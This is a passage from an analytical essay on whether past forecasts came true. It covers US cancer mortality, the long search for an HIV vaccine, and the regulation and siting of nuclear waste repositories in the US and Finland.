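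Eleven years later, in *Cancer Undefeated*, Bailar and Gornik (1997) found that the cancer death rate in 1994 was still 6% higher than in 1970, though it had dropped by 1% since 1991. They credited treatment with the much better outlook for children. But only 1,699 of the 529,904 Americans who died of cancer in 1993 were under 15, so curing every childhood cancer would hardly have changed the total. They expected the rate to keep falling, mostly because people were smoking less.

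Bailar was right about the NCI's goal and that the rate would keep falling. Holland was right about breast cancer. Its death rate peaked in 1989 and had fallen by 44% by 2023. One study attributes three-quarters of the improvement to better treatment. Much of that treatment was already in trials in the 1970s, so its benefits were indeed missing from the 1982 figures.

### Where the fall in deaths came from

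By 2023 the US cancer death rate was 34% below its 1991 peak. Siegel and colleagues calculate that 4.8 million more Americans would have died of cancer if the rate had stayed at that peak. Measuring from the peak makes the improvement look a little larger, because cigarettes had helped to push the rate up. From 1975 to 2023, the rate fell by about 28%. Siegel and colleagues project that 626,140 Americans will die of cancer in 2026, nearly twice as many as in the year before the 1969 advertisement.

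In 2024 Katrina Goddard and colleagues used statistical models to estimate what had averted deaths from five common cancers in the United States between 1975 and 2020.

| Cancer | Deaths averted | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 3.45 million | Less smoking (98%) |
| Breast | 1.03 million | Treatment (75%) |
| Bowel | 0.94 million | Screening (79%) |
| Prostate | 0.36 million | Screening (56%) |
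| Cervical | 0.16 million | Screening (100%) |

Across the five cancers, less smoking accounts for about 57% of the deaths averted, screening for 23% and treatment for 20%. The treatment share understates its overall contribution, because the study left out leukaemia, lymphoma and melanoma. Treatment's contribution has also grown recently. In men, lung cancer deaths have been falling by 4.7% a year but new cases by only 3%, so patients must be living longer or not dying of the disease. Deaths from melanoma fell by nearly 6% a year between 2013 and 2017, after new drugs arrived for patients whose cancer had spread.

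The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1964 to 11% in 2023. Scientists had to discover that smoking causes cancer, but after that the decline came mostly from persuasion, taxes and smoking bans. The largest single reduction in cancer deaths came mainly from this change in behaviour rather than from the cures that had been promised.

### Was cancer solved?

The claim that a cure is possible is true of several cancers. Cisplatin has cured men with testicular cancer, which proves that a cure for that cancer is possible but not that one is possible for pancreatic cancer. Nobody has shown that a single treatment could cure all cancers, and the differences between tumours make it unlikely. The claim that a cure will eventually be found has come true for some cancers and remains open for the rest.

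Cancer research missed its goals for 1976, 2000 and 2015, and is behind schedule on its goal for 2047. These goals covered cancer as a whole, so curing a rare type did little to meet them. A prediction in 1969 that childhood leukaemia would be cured within thirty years would have been correct if a survival rate above 80% counts as success.

Predictions about how cancer would be cured did poorly. In the 1970s the NCI spent heavily on a search for viruses that cause human cancer, but most cancers turned out to have other causes. The research did unexpectedly help produce a treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia. The gene behind that disease is a damaged form of one that researchers had first found in a virus that gives mice leukaemia, and knowing what the gene's protein did gave the makers of the drug imatinib their target.

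The claim that people will use a technical solution once it exists is only partly true. Low-dose scans reduce lung cancer deaths among heavy smokers, but only 18% of eligible Americans had one in 2022. Human papillomaviruses cause nearly all cervical cancer, and a vaccine against them, available since 2006, can virtually eliminate the disease. In 2023, 84% of teenagers in Rhode Island were up to date with the vaccine, but only 38% were in Mississippi, which has one of the highest rates of cervical cancer in the country.

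## A vaccine against HIV

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US secretary of health and human services, announced that government scientists had found the probable cause of AIDS, the virus now called HIV. She hoped a vaccine would be ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is no effective vaccine, though drugs now provide much of the protection people wanted from one.

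### "Ready for testing"

Heckler promised less than people remember. According to the official text, which McGinnis (1984), a senior health official, sent to colleagues two weeks later, she hoped to have a vaccine "ready for testing in about two years". A vaccine at that stage still needs years of trials, and most candidates fail them.

News reports almost immediately played down or dropped the qualification. AP, the American news agency, quoted it far down its report but opened with "the possibility of developing a preventive vaccine within two or three years". In New Zealand, NZPA-Reuter's *Researchers claim A.I.D.S. breakthrough* reported that a vaccine might be developed within two years. Even the government's own timeline, in the Office of NIH History's *In Their Own Words*, describes Heckler as hoping that a vaccine could be "produced" in that time.

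The forecast was nearly right as worded. According to *Progress and Challenges in HIV-1 Vaccine Research*, the first early-stage trial in people began in 1987, about a year late.

Heckler later judged herself more harshly. In Frontline's January 2006 interview *Margaret Heckler*, she recalled asking her department's leaders when a vaccine would be available, but they "really didn't know". She then asked Robert Gallo, whose laboratory at the National Cancer Institute had identified the virus, "and he said two years". She gave Gallo's estimate at the press conference without mentioning the officials' uncertainty. In the interview, she called the estimate "totally incorrect" and said nobody had known how difficult the replication of the virus would prove. This is her own account, 22 years after the event, but it resembles the story of the fusion scientists who gave journalists a number because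 "we don't know" was not an acceptable answer.

At least one sceptic was also too hopeful. MIT Technology Review's *The Long Fight Ahead* (2010) reprints a 1984 column in which the science journalist Judith Randal mocked Heckler's announcement. Randal thought a vaccine was "probably six to eight years away", or 1992 at the latest.

### Why it seemed reasonable

Vaccines had already eradicated smallpox and nearly eliminated polio from rich countries. Most vaccines worked by prompting an immune response that the body could already make. People who recover from measles are immune for life, for example, so a measles vaccine only has to expose the immune system to a weakened virus to prompt the same response.

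Researchers also had a promising new method, which was to put the gene for a surface protein of the hepatitis B virus into yeast, which then made the protein in quantity. American regulators licensed the resulting vaccine in 1986. *Major Scientific Hurdles in HIV Vaccine Development* describes how HIV researchers took it as their model. HIV also has a surface protein, gp120, which it uses to enter cells. Gallo therefore had much more to go on in 1984 than Bhabha did when he promised fusion power, because Gallo knew the cause of the disease, could grow the virus in bulk, and could point to a similar vaccine that was close to approval.

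People almost never recover from HIV infection, so researchers had no natural immunity to copy and did not know which immune response to aim for. A few infected people hold off AIDS for more than a decade without treatment. Some sex workers in Nairobi stayed uninfected despite repeated exposure, but their protection seemed to last only while the exposure continued.

HIV also mutates very fast. An untreated patient produces about ten billion virus particles a day, with frequent copying errors, so some particles escape whatever antibodies the patient makes. Ohid Yaqub (2015), in *Explaining Variation in Medical Innovation*, cites an estimate that after six years the virus in one person can be as varied as influenza worldwide during an outbreak. The main subtypes of HIV differ even more, by up to 40% of their genetic sequence. The parts of the virus that attract the most antibodies also vary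 the most, while a coat of sugar molecules hides many of the parts that can't easily change.

Another difficulty is that HIV inserts its genes into the chromosomes of the cells it infects. Some of these cells then lie dormant, and neither drugs nor the immune system can find them. During treatment their number halves about every 44 months. At that rate, a patient who starts with a million would need about 73 years to get down to one. Many vaccines allow a mild infection that the body then clears, but an HIV vaccine probably has to stop the virus within hours or days.

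Permanent infection also ruled out the oldest ways of making a vaccine. A weakened live virus might mutate back to full strength, or cause AIDS after thirty years instead of ten, and nobody could exclude that without a thirty-year trial. A factory making a killed-virus vaccine might fail to kill all the virus, as one manufacturer of polio vaccine did in 1955. Most developers therefore used only pieces of HIV, which can't cause infection but give the immune system less of the virus to recognize.

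Finally, no animal was an adequate substitute for people in vaccine tests. The Independent's *PROHIBITED* describes an experiment in which researchers injected six chimpanzees with live HIV. The two that had received gp120 stayed free of the virus, while the two untreated animals and the two that had received a related protein, gp160, became infected. The result was encouraging, but chimpanzees with HIV don't develop AIDS, and a single injection is not how people catch it. Macaque monkeys do fall ill from a related virus, SIV, and researchers have built hybrids of SIV and HIV that kill them within a year. But laboratories used different strains and different macaque species, so they often couldn't compare their results. No one knew which of these models, if any, would predict what happened in people.

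### Nine trials

An efficacy trial gives some volunteers the vaccine and others a placebo, then compares how many in each group become infected. Efficacy is the share of infections that the vaccine prevents:

efficacy = 1 − (infection rate with vaccine / infection rate with placebo)

Most of the results below come from *Clinical immunogenicity assessment of HIV/AIDS vaccines* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), and several of the trial sizes come from *Navigating the Complexities of HIV Vaccine Development*.

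| Trial | Participants | Vaccine | Efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAX004, 1998–2003 | About 5,400, mostly gay and bisexual men, in North America and the Netherlands | gp120 | 6%, not significant |
| VAX003, ended 2003 | People who injected drugs in Bangkok | gp120 | 0% |
| STEP, 2004–2007 | About 3,000, mostly gay and bisexual men | HIV genes in a cold virus | None; stopped early |
| RV144, 2003–2009 | 16,402 adults in Thailand | HIV genes in a canarypox virus, then gp120 | 31% |
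| HVTN 505, 2009–2013 | About 2,500 men and transgender women in the United States | HIV genes as DNA, then in a cold virus | None; stopped early |
| Uhambo, 2016–2020 | 5,407 adults in South Africa | The Thai method, adapted to a local subtype | None; stopped early |
| Imbokodo, 2017–2021 | 2,636 women in southern Africa | Genes from many strains in a cold virus, then protein | 14%, not significant |
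| Mosaico, 2019–2023 | 3,900 men and transgender people in Europe and the Americas | Similar to Imbokodo | None; stopped early |

The gp120 vaccines produced antibodies, as they had in chimpanzees, but these could not block the strains that people were catching. The designers of STEP tried to train the white blood cells that kill infected cells. Three-quarters of the vaccinated volunteers showed the intended response, but an early analysis in 2007 found no protection. More vaccinated than unvaccinated volunteers had become infected, and the extra risk was concentrated among uncircumcised men who already had antibodies to the cold virus. Phambili, a South African trial of the same vaccine, also stopped that year, bringing the total to nine.

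aidsmap's *Scientists are developing on-target HIV vaccines to avoid unhelpful immune responses* (2026) notes that the Thai trial is the only one to have produced a significant result. Each group had about 8,200 people, and 51 became infected with HIV in the vaccinated group compared with 74 in the unvaccinated group, an efficacy of 31% (1 − 51/74). Including seven people who were later found to have had HIV before their first injection reduced the efficacy to 26%, which was not statistically significant. Even if all nine vaccines had been useless, there was about a one in five chance that at least one trial would show a statistically significant benefit.

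Some evidence suggests that the effect was real. Vaccinated people with more antibodies against one region of the surface protein, called V2, were less likely to become infected. But in Uhambo, a trial that tried to extend the Thai result to South Africa, there were slightly more infections with the vaccine than without it. Genoveffa Franchini of the National Cancer Institute blames a change of adjuvant, the ingredient that strengthens the immune response. The new one produced a stronger but less specific reaction. She may be right, but the vaccine proteins also came from a different subtype and the South African volunteers faced a much higher risk of infection, so we can't tell from the trial which difference mattered. The Thai vaccine probably protected people weakly and briefly, if it protected them at all.

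Another pair of trials gave better evidence that protection is possible. Volunteers received infusions of VRC01, an antibody that blocks many strains of HIV, instead of a vaccine. The infusions did not significantly reduce infections overall, because only about 30% of circulating strains are sensitive to VRC01. Efficacy against those strains was 75%. The right antibody can therefore prevent infection, but nobody has yet found a vaccine that makes people produce enough of these antibodies.

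### Yaqub's 34 diseases

Lack of money does not explain these failures well. Yaqub, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, noted that an HIV vaccine had a potentially lucrative market, a high public profile and almost $1 billion a year for research. He also thought that calling the problem "technically difficult" explained little unless someone could say what made it difficult.

His answer was that developers need a way to learn from their mistakes. They can learn directly in people if the disease is safe enough, meaning that its symptoms normally clear, perhaps with routine treatment. Otherwise they can learn in animals, if some animal develops a similar disease. If they can do neither, progress should be slow. Yaqub sorted HIV and 33 other diseases, or groups of diseases, by these two conditions:

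| | Good animal model | No good animal model |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe enough to learn in people** | Influenza, tetanus, cholera, typhoid, *Streptococcus pyogenes* infections | Measles, mumps, rubella, adenovirus, chickenpox, whooping cough |
| **Too dangerous to learn in people** | Polio, hepatitis A, hepatitis B, meningitis, diphtheria, yellow fever, anthrax, rabies, human papillomavirus, rotavirus, chlamydia, syphilis, Ebola | HIV, tuberculosis, malaria, dengue, gonorrhoea, hepatitis C, Epstein–Barr virus, herpes simplex, *Shigella* dysentery, cytomegalovirus |

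Yaqub found no good vaccine against any of the ten diseases in the bottom right corner, only weak ones against tuberculosis and malaria. Of the other 24 diseases, 20 had a licensed vaccine.

Developers of the measles vaccine managed without a good animal model. Most measles patients recover, so researchers could try weakened viruses in people fairly early, an approach that Yaqub calls "guts and judgement". For dangerous diseases such as rabies, they worked out safety in animals first. Where both kinds of learning were available, he thinks demand mattered most. Developers produced vaccines against the 2009 pandemic influenza very quickly, but barely improved the typhoid vaccine for almost a century, presumably because rich countries had cleaned up their water.

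The four exceptions, which had conditions that favoured a vaccine but lacked one, were chlamydia, syphilis, *Streptococcus pyogenes* and Ebola. The first three respond to antibiotics, which probably reduced the demand for a vaccine. Ebola was hardly an exception, because candidate vaccines had protected monkeys long before the 2014 West African epidemic created an urgent need, and regulators approved one in 2019. These cases suggest that a way to learn is close to necessary for a good vaccine, but that somebody also has to want the vaccine enough to pay for the work.

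### How polio became easier

A disease can change groups. Yaqub says that polio, diphtheria and yellow fever were at first among the difficult diseases, and that each got a vaccine after researchers developed better animal models.

Scientists had been able to give monkeys polio since 1908, but for decades they relied on a strain that had adapted to nerve tissue. As a result, many of them wrongly thought that the virus travelled only along nerves, where antibodies could hardly reach it. In 1935 two American teams nevertheless tested vaccines on thousands of children, some of whom caught polio and died. In the 1940s Isabel Morgan, at Johns Hopkins University, showed that killed virus could protect monkeys even against an injection into the brain. Paralysis made the result of each test easy to see. Other researchers learned to grow the virus outside nerve tissue and found it in the blood of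 infected animals, and Jonas Salk's vaccine followed in 1955.

The change came faster with yellow fever. Researchers showed in the late 1920s that rhesus monkeys could catch it, and Max Theiler soon found a way to infect mice, which were far cheaper. Theiler's team had a successful vaccine by 1937. Guinea pigs let researchers study the diphtheria bacterium's toxin and measure the strength of treatments against it. A safe vaccine based on the inactivated toxin arrived in the 1920s.

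These histories support Yaqub's claim that difficulty is not fixed, though they don't prove that animal models reduced it. Polio researchers gained a new way to grow the virus at about the same time, and Salk could not have made enough vaccine without it. His vaccine also came 47 years after researchers first infected a monkey with polio, because an animal model is of limited use until researchers know what its illness has in common with the human one.

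### How far to trust the pattern

Yaqub presents the study as a tentative first step. He chose diseases to fill all four groups, then picked at random from a British government list of dangerous microbes. This is better than choosing famous cases, but it means the share of his sample with vaccines is not a base rate for diseases in general.

Yaqub also had to use judgement to sort the diseases, and he already knew which vaccines existed. He avoided the government's risk ratings because they partly depend on whether there is a vaccine, but his categories have a similar weakness. He counts tetanus as safe, although it often kills people who don't get intensive care, and gonorrhoea as dangerous, although antibiotics normally cure it. He lists herpes among the diseases without a good animal model, but guinea pigs get recurring genital herpes much as people do. Reclassifying a few diseases would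 weaken the pattern, though probably not remove it.

Dengue and malaria are a harder test because regulators have licensed better vaccines against both. The first dengue vaccine, licensed in 2015, raised the risk of severe illness in people who had never had dengue. Regulators have since approved two that more people can use, one from Japan's Takeda in 2022 and one from Brazil's Butantan Institute in 2025. The World Health Organization recommended a malaria vaccine in 2021 and a second in 2023. In places with seasonal malaria, the second prevented about three-quarters of cases in the first year after vaccination, although protection fades without boosters.

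These vaccines count against Yaqub's table but fit his explanation fairly well. Since the 1980s researchers have deliberately infected volunteers with malaria, watched them closely and cured them with drugs at the first sign of infection in the blood. They also tested a version of the Brazilian dengue vaccine by exposing volunteers to a weakened dengue virus. Both methods let researchers learn safely from infections in people. Nobody can do the same with HIV, because no drug reliably removes the virus once infection is established.

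### Drugs instead of a vaccine

People who already had AIDS could accept risks that healthy volunteers could not. Yaqub argues that this let researchers improve treatments by testing them directly in patients, even without a good animal model. AZT, which American regulators approved in 1987, was toxic and worked only for a time, because the virus became resistant. But dying patients were willing to take it, and what doctors learned helped in developing the next drugs. By the mid-1990s, a blood test could show within weeks whether a treatment was reducing the amount of virus.

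Combinations of three drugs then succeeded where single drugs had failed, because the virus rarely has the mutations to resist all three at once. American deaths from AIDS fell by more than half between 1995 and 1997. Patients who keep taking the drugs can now expect a nearly normal lifespan, and those with undetectable levels of virus don't pass it on through sex.

The same kinds of drug can protect people who don't have HIV. American regulators approved a preventive pill in 2012, but many people found it hard to take every day. Lenacapavir, from the American company Gilead, is injected only twice a year because it dissolves slowly under the skin. It interferes with the protein shell around the virus's genes. In a trial of young women in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 who received it became infected, compared with 16 of 1,068 who received a daily pill. In a second trial, mostly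 of gay and bisexual men, two of about 2,180 who received lenacapavir became infected, a rate of 0.1% a year, compared with an estimated 2.4% without preventive drugs.

No HIV vaccine has come close to these results. But lenacapavir protects people only while they keep getting the injections, whereas a good vaccine might last for many years and would suit people who seldom see a doctor. Cost is the other obstacle. Lenacapavir's American list price was more than $28,000 a year when regulators approved it in 2025, though generic manufacturers have agreed to supply it to about 120 poorer countries from 2027 for around $40 a year. Some 1.3 million people still caught HIV in 2024, and most of them could have avoided it with existing drugs and condoms.

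### What the research produced

HIV vaccine research helped to produce COVID-19 vaccines. Drew Weissman wanted to make an HIV vaccine when he and Katalin Karikó began the work that made messenger RNA, or mRNA, usable in vaccines. HIV researchers had also learned to hold a viral surface protein in the shape it has before it enters a cell, partly by inserting proline, a stiff building block. Several of the main COVID-19 vaccines used the same method on the coronavirus. Johnson & Johnson's vaccine used the carrier virus from the Imbokodo and Mosaico trials, and the American network that ran HIV vaccine trials helped to test several of the COVID-19 vaccines. Research on other viruses contributed too, so nobody can say how much later the vaccines would have come without HIV research.

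COVID-19 was also much easier to vaccinate against. Most people recover from it, and hamsters and monkeys can catch it. It also spread quickly, so trials got results sooner. Pfizer and BioNTech's main trial recorded 170 cases in less than four months, 162 of them in the placebo group. The Thai HIV trial took about six years and $119 million to collect 125 infections.

HIV vaccine researchers now mostly try to induce broadly neutralising antibodies, such as VRC01, which block many strains. Some infected people develop them after several years, too late to clear the virus. The cells that produce these antibodies descend from rare precursors and must acquire many mutations. Researchers plan to activate those precursors with one injection, then guide their descendants with a series of slightly different proteins. Yu and colleagues report that the early steps have worked in people. Pandey's *Experimental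 HIV Vaccine Shows Breakthrough Promise In Primate Study* reports that in 2026 a full series produced broadly neutralising antibodies in about 44% of macaques. This is progress, but the gp120 vaccines also gave promising results in animals.

In 2025 the US government decided not to renew funding for two large research consortia working on these antibodies. The success of preventive drugs has also made vaccine trials harder, because researchers can't ethically withhold the drugs from volunteers. If everyone in a vaccine trial took lenacapavir, the trial would need about 24 times as many people to record the same number of infections. Gray (2026), who proposes a new trial design to deal with such problems, expects the next efficacy trial to be at least five years away. Its results are therefore unlikely before the mid-2030s, half a century after Heckler's announcement.

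## Disposal of nuclear waste

Spent nuclear fuel stays dangerous for tens of thousands of years, and most specialists think burying it deep in stable rock is the best way to dispose of it. For decades the United States licensed reactors on the official finding that someone would build such a repository in time, but the country still has none. *Nuclear Waste Storage Sites In The United States* (Larson, 2026) notes that no other country has one either, though Finland licensed the first in October 2026 and is preparing to open it.

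### "Can and will"

After four to six years in a reactor, fuel no longer produces energy efficiently. It comes out hot, and radioactive enough that it could kill a person standing nearby within minutes, so operators keep it in deep pools of water. The companies that built the early American plants made these pools small because they expected the fuel to leave after a few years, either for disposal or for reprocessing, which extracts reusable uranium and plutonium. But commercial reprocessing never became established, and in 1977 President Carter suspended it indefinitely for fear that the plutonium would help other countries build nuclear weapons.

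In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, rejected a petition from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, to stop issuing licences until it had determined whether the waste could be disposed of safely. The NRC replied that it would not go on licensing reactors without reasonable confidence that the waste "can and will in due course be disposed of safely", and that it had this confidence. It was thus claiming both that safe disposal was possible and that it would eventually happen.

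Meanwhile the pools were filling up. The Vermont Yankee plant asked to store 2,000 fuel assemblies in a pool meant for 600, and the Prairie Island plant in Minnesota asked to raise its limit from 198 to 687. Without permission, both would have had to shut down. Opponents argued that the pools might become permanent dumps if no repository opened, and that the NRC should consider this before giving permission. An NRC appeal board answered that the 1977 policy had already settled the matter.

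In *State of Minnesota v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1979), the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, let the plants use the extra space but observed that the NRC had never held a proceeding devoted to testing its confidence. The court told the NRC to consider whether there was reasonable assurance of an off-site solution by 2007–09, when the plants' licences would expire, and if not, whether the fuel could safely stay at the plants.

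The judgment also contains two early criticisms of the inference that a problem will be solved because it is technical. It quotes an earlier opinion in which Edward Tamm, one of the judges, wrote that the law forbids "glibly assuring critics that technological advancement can be counted upon to save us". It also cites a March 1979 report to the president, which warned that local resistance and similar problems "may well be more difficult than finding solutions to remaining technical problems".

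### The moving date

The NRC answered in August 1984 with its Waste Confidence decision. It found reasonable assurance that safe disposal in a mined repository was technically feasible, and that at least one repository would be available by 2007–09, the dates the court had asked about. It also found that fuel could safely stay in storage for at least 30 years after a reactor's licence expired. It conceded that the decision was "unavoidably in the nature of a prediction" and promised to review it at least every five years.

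Congress had just passed the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, which set a timetable and made nuclear utilities pay for the work. The NRC thought the act had greatly reduced the political uncertainty. Public interest groups replied that it was full of ambiguities and not enough to support a date.

In its first review, the NRC (1990) moved the expected date for a repository to the first quarter of the twenty-first century, explaining that naming a single year would imply false precision. It also extended the time between reviews to ten years. It remained as confident as before that a repository was feasible, stating that one required no major technological breakthrough. It left these positions unchanged in 1999.

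The next revision, the NRC's *Consideration of Environmental Impacts of Temporary Storage of Spent Fuel* (2010), dropped the date and said only that a repository would be available "when necessary". The NRC thought the government could build one within 25 to 35 years of deciding to, but thought political and social obstacles made it premature to predict a date. Nevada, which was fighting a proposed repository at Yucca Mountain, and the nuclear industry's main lobby group supported leaving out the date. Several other states and environmental groups wanted to keep a date, partly to give the government an incentive to act.

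| Year | Is safe disposal feasible? | When will a repository be available? | How long can fuel stay in storage after a reactor's licence ends? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Yes | By 2007–09 | At least 30 years |
| 1990 | Yes | By 2025 | At least 30 years |
| 2010 | Yes | "When necessary" | At least 60 years |
| 2014 | Yes, in the supporting study | The rule gives no date | Indefinitely, with maintenance |

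The NRC's finding that disposal was feasible did not change in thirty years. Its expected date for a repository moved from about 25 years away in 1984 to as much as 35 years away in 1990, and it later stopped giving a date. The 1990 forecast would have proved wrong at the end of 2025 if the NRC had kept it.

### The court asks what happens otherwise

Four states, an Indian community and several environmental groups challenged the 2010 decision, and the D.C. Circuit struck it down in *State of New York v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2012). The judges shared the challengers' "considerable skepticism" that anyone could overcome the political barriers to a repository, but they didn't rule on that point. They based their ruling on a law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions.

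Under that law, an agency has to consider both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. It can ignore the consequences only if the chance of harm is effectively zero. "Reasonable assurance" of a repository is a much weaker standard. An agency that is 90% sure a repository will open in time still has to say what happens if it does not. The NRC had not done so, and the court remarked that it apparently had "no long-term plan other than hoping for a geologic repository".

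The court found similar gaps in the NRC's case for longer storage. Some pools had leaked into groundwater, and the NRC argued that the leaks had done negligible harm to health. The court replied that this might have been luck and was little evidence about the harm from leaks over another thirty years. The NRC had also estimated the chance of a fire in a drained pool without examining the damage a fire would do.

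The NRC stopped issuing licences that depended on the decision and spent two years on a new study. The resulting rule, *Continued Storage of Spent Nuclear Fuel* (2014), is based on three scenarios. In the first, which the NRC still thought most likely, a repository opens within 60 years of the end of a reactor's licensed life. In the second it opens later, and in the third it never opens. The study found mostly small environmental effects in all three, assuming that regulators continue to exist and that somebody replaces the storage casks about once a century. The D.C. Circuit (2016) upheld the rule, though it noted that the country still "lacks a permanent solution".

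The text of the rule does not mention whether a repository is feasible or when one would open. An NRC staff paper explained that the agency no longer needed a repository to set a time limit for its analysis, because it had analysed indefinite storage. Licensing could therefore continue without a forecast that a repository would open.

### Copper, clay and rock

A repository has to isolate used fuel without anyone looking after it. Finland's repository, Onkalo, lies about 430 metres down in 1.9-billion-year-old bedrock. World Nuclear News' *Finnish regulator gives positive decision on used fuel repository* (2026) lists its barriers. Operators will seal the fuel in an iron canister with a copper shell and surround it with bentonite, a clay that swells when wet. They will then fill the tunnel with more clay and plug it.

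Each barrier has a different function. The iron gives the canister strength, and the copper resists corrosion. The wet clay closes gaps and cushions the canister against small movements of the rock. It also stops water from flowing, so dissolved substances can move through it only by diffusion. If a canister fails, the ceramic fuel dissolves very slowly in water without oxygen, and whatever escapes still has to travel through hundreds of metres of rock with little moving water.

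Spent fuel becomes less radioactive over time. Caesium-137 and strontium-90, which produce much of the early heat and radiation, fall to about a thousandth of their original amount in 300 years. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of 24,100 years, so about 6% of it remains after 100,000 years. Posiva, the company that built the Onkalo repository, says the fuel is by then about as radioactive as the uranium ore it came from.

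Nobody can run a 100,000-year test, so engineers measure how fast each barrier deteriorates and extrapolate. The copper shell is about five centimetres thick, so to last 100,000 years it must lose less than half a thousandth of a millimetre a year on average. At that rate, it would lose a hundredth of a millimetre in a twenty-year experiment, which is measurable. Once the trapped oxygen is gone, the main threat is sulphide in the groundwater, and engineers can calculate how much of it could reach the copper through the clay.

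They then model what could go wrong, such as an ice sheet kilometres thick pressing on the rock, or an earthquake when the ice melts. They also assume that some canisters fail early and calculate the radiation dose that people living above would receive. Finnish rules limit this dose to 0.1 millisieverts a year, a small fraction of what people get from natural sources, for at least the first several thousand years.

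Natural uranium deposits provide a partial check on geological disposal. The Cigar Lake deposit in Canada formed more than a billion years ago and lies over 400 metres down, surrounded by clay, with no radioactive trace at the surface. At Oklo in Gabon, uranium ore sustained natural chain reactions about two billion years ago, and most of the resulting plutonium decayed close to where it formed. These sites show that rock can hold such materials for very long periods. But they are a biased sample, because geologists cannot find deposits that dissolved and washed away.

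The calculations can still be wrong. In Sweden, which plans to use the same method, researchers at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology argued that copper corrodes even in pure water without oxygen. In 2018 a Swedish court advised the government to get more evidence about the copper canisters before approving the repository. The government approved it in 2022, after its nuclear regulator concluded that the effect was not a serious threat. In 1990 the NRC admitted that nobody could test long-term models as thoroughly as short-term ones. American rules therefore require a "reasonable expectation" of safety rather than proof.

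### What stopped Yucca Mountain

The 1982 act required the Department of Energy to compare several sites and start taking spent fuel from utilities by 31 January 1998. By 1986 the department had shortlisted sites in Texas, Washington state and Nevada. In 1987 Congress ordered it to study only the Nevada site, Yucca Mountain. The speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington state, while Nevada had little influence and no commercial reactors. Nevada's governor vetoed the site in 2002 and Congress overrode the veto, both as the act allowed.

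The Department of Energy applied for a licence for the Yucca Mountain repository in 2008. By then Harry Reid of Nevada, who opposed the project, led the Senate, and Barack Obama had promised during his campaign to stop it. His administration moved to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress stopped the funding. Bureaucracy Times' *Yucca Mountain Is Dead. Except It Isn't* (2026) puts the amount spent at nearly $15 billion. Yucca Mountain has never stored any spent fuel, but it is still the only site where American law allows a repository for it.

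The science was also unsettled. Yucca Mountain is a ridge of volcanic rock, and the tunnels would have been above the water table, where air can reach the waste and oxygen makes spent fuel dissolve more easily. In the 1990s researchers found evidence in the tunnels suggesting that some rainwater had seeped down within about fifty years, much faster than expected, though later tests disagreed. The design came to depend on canisters of a corrosion-resistant alloy and on titanium shields to keep off dripping water. The safety case therefore relied on another promise, that the department would install the shields about a century later, just before closing the repository.

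In 2013 a court ordered the NRC to continue its review with what money it had left. By early 2015 its staff had found that the design met nearly all the safety requirements, apart from some missing land and water rights. Nevada had raised hundreds of objections, and no judge has heard them. The technical case therefore looked good but was untested when politicians ended the project. The NRC later acknowledged that "technical knowledge and experience alone are not sufficient" to win the public acceptance a repository needs.

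### Finland's licence

In 1983 Finland planned to choose a site by 2000 and begin disposal in about 2020. Geologists screened the whole country and studied four places in detail. Finnish law gives the host municipality a veto that the national government can't override. Support was strongest in the two municipalities that already had nuclear plants, and Posiva chose one of them, Eurajoki, on the southwest coast. Its council had opposed a repository until the mid-1990s, but in January 2000 it voted in favour by 20 to 7. The repository would bring jobs and property tax to a place that already depended on its reactors. Parliament approved the choice in 2001 by 159 to 3, and excavation began in 2004.

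The later stages took longer than planned. Posiva applied for an operating licence at the end of 2021, hoping to start in March 2024. The government asked the nuclear regulator, STUK, for an opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline several times. eNCA's *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository* (2026) reported that STUK gave its approval in August 2026 and the government granted the licence on 22 October.

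The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of uranium in about 3,300 canisters, according to World Nuclear News' *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository* (2026). Posiva still has to complete its underground trials, and STUK has to inspect the results, before it can bury any fuel. The company has given no starting date. It expects to bury up to 60 canisters a year and to finish in the 2120s. It must submit an updated long-term safety case within ten years.

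Finland is therefore at least six years behind a timetable it set 43 years ago, which is far better than the American record. Its problem was also easier, because the two companies that produce the waste own Posiva and all the fuel comes from five reactors. The United States has about 95,000 tonnes of spent fuel (Joule Post, *95,000 Tons of Spent Nuclear Fuel Sit in Pools and Casks*, 2026), more than the 70,000 tonnes the law would allow in Yucca Mountain. At Onkalo's top speed, burying the American fuel would take about 800 years. An American repository would have to work much faster, and would probably have to accept fuel from dozens of states.

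Local consent is not always enough. Nye County, which contains Yucca Mountain, generally supported the project, but the state government opposed it. In 2010 the county asked the NRC to keep a date. The Trump administration is now looking for willing states. *Five states selected as candidates for nuclear waste storage* (Patteson, 2026) reports that it chose five candidates for storing waste in July 2026. Larson notes that the agreements also cover reprocessing. These steps are not yet a plan for a permanent repository.

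### Was it reasonable to build first?

The NRC was probably right about feasibility. A strict regulator has examined a complete design and found it safe, although no spent fuel has been buried yet and nobody alive will see how the canisters perform. Storage, the fallback, has also worked so far. After at least five years in a pool, fuel can move to dry casks of steel and concrete, which air cools without fans or pumps. Pools have contaminated groundwater, but radiation from stored commercial fuel is not known to have killed any member of the American public. If the NRC had granted the 1977 petition, utilities would probably have burned more coal, which kills many people every year through air pollution.

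The consequences have mostly been financial. Utilities sued the government for breach of contract because it didn't take the fuel in 1998, and it has paid $12.2 billion in judgments. Larson counts 80 storage sites, 26 of which no longer have an operating reactor to bring in revenue. The fund that utilities paid into for disposal holds more than $50 billion, but Zaremba (2026) notes in *The U.S. Has $50 Billion for Nuclear Waste* that nobody can spend it without approval from Congress.

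Critics argue that the policy helped cause the delay. As long as the NRC had confidence in a future repository, no utility lost its licence because one hadn't been built, and taxpayers now pay for the extra storage. The court's 2012 ruling briefly changed this by holding up licences, but the NRC could satisfy the court with a better study, and did so in two years.

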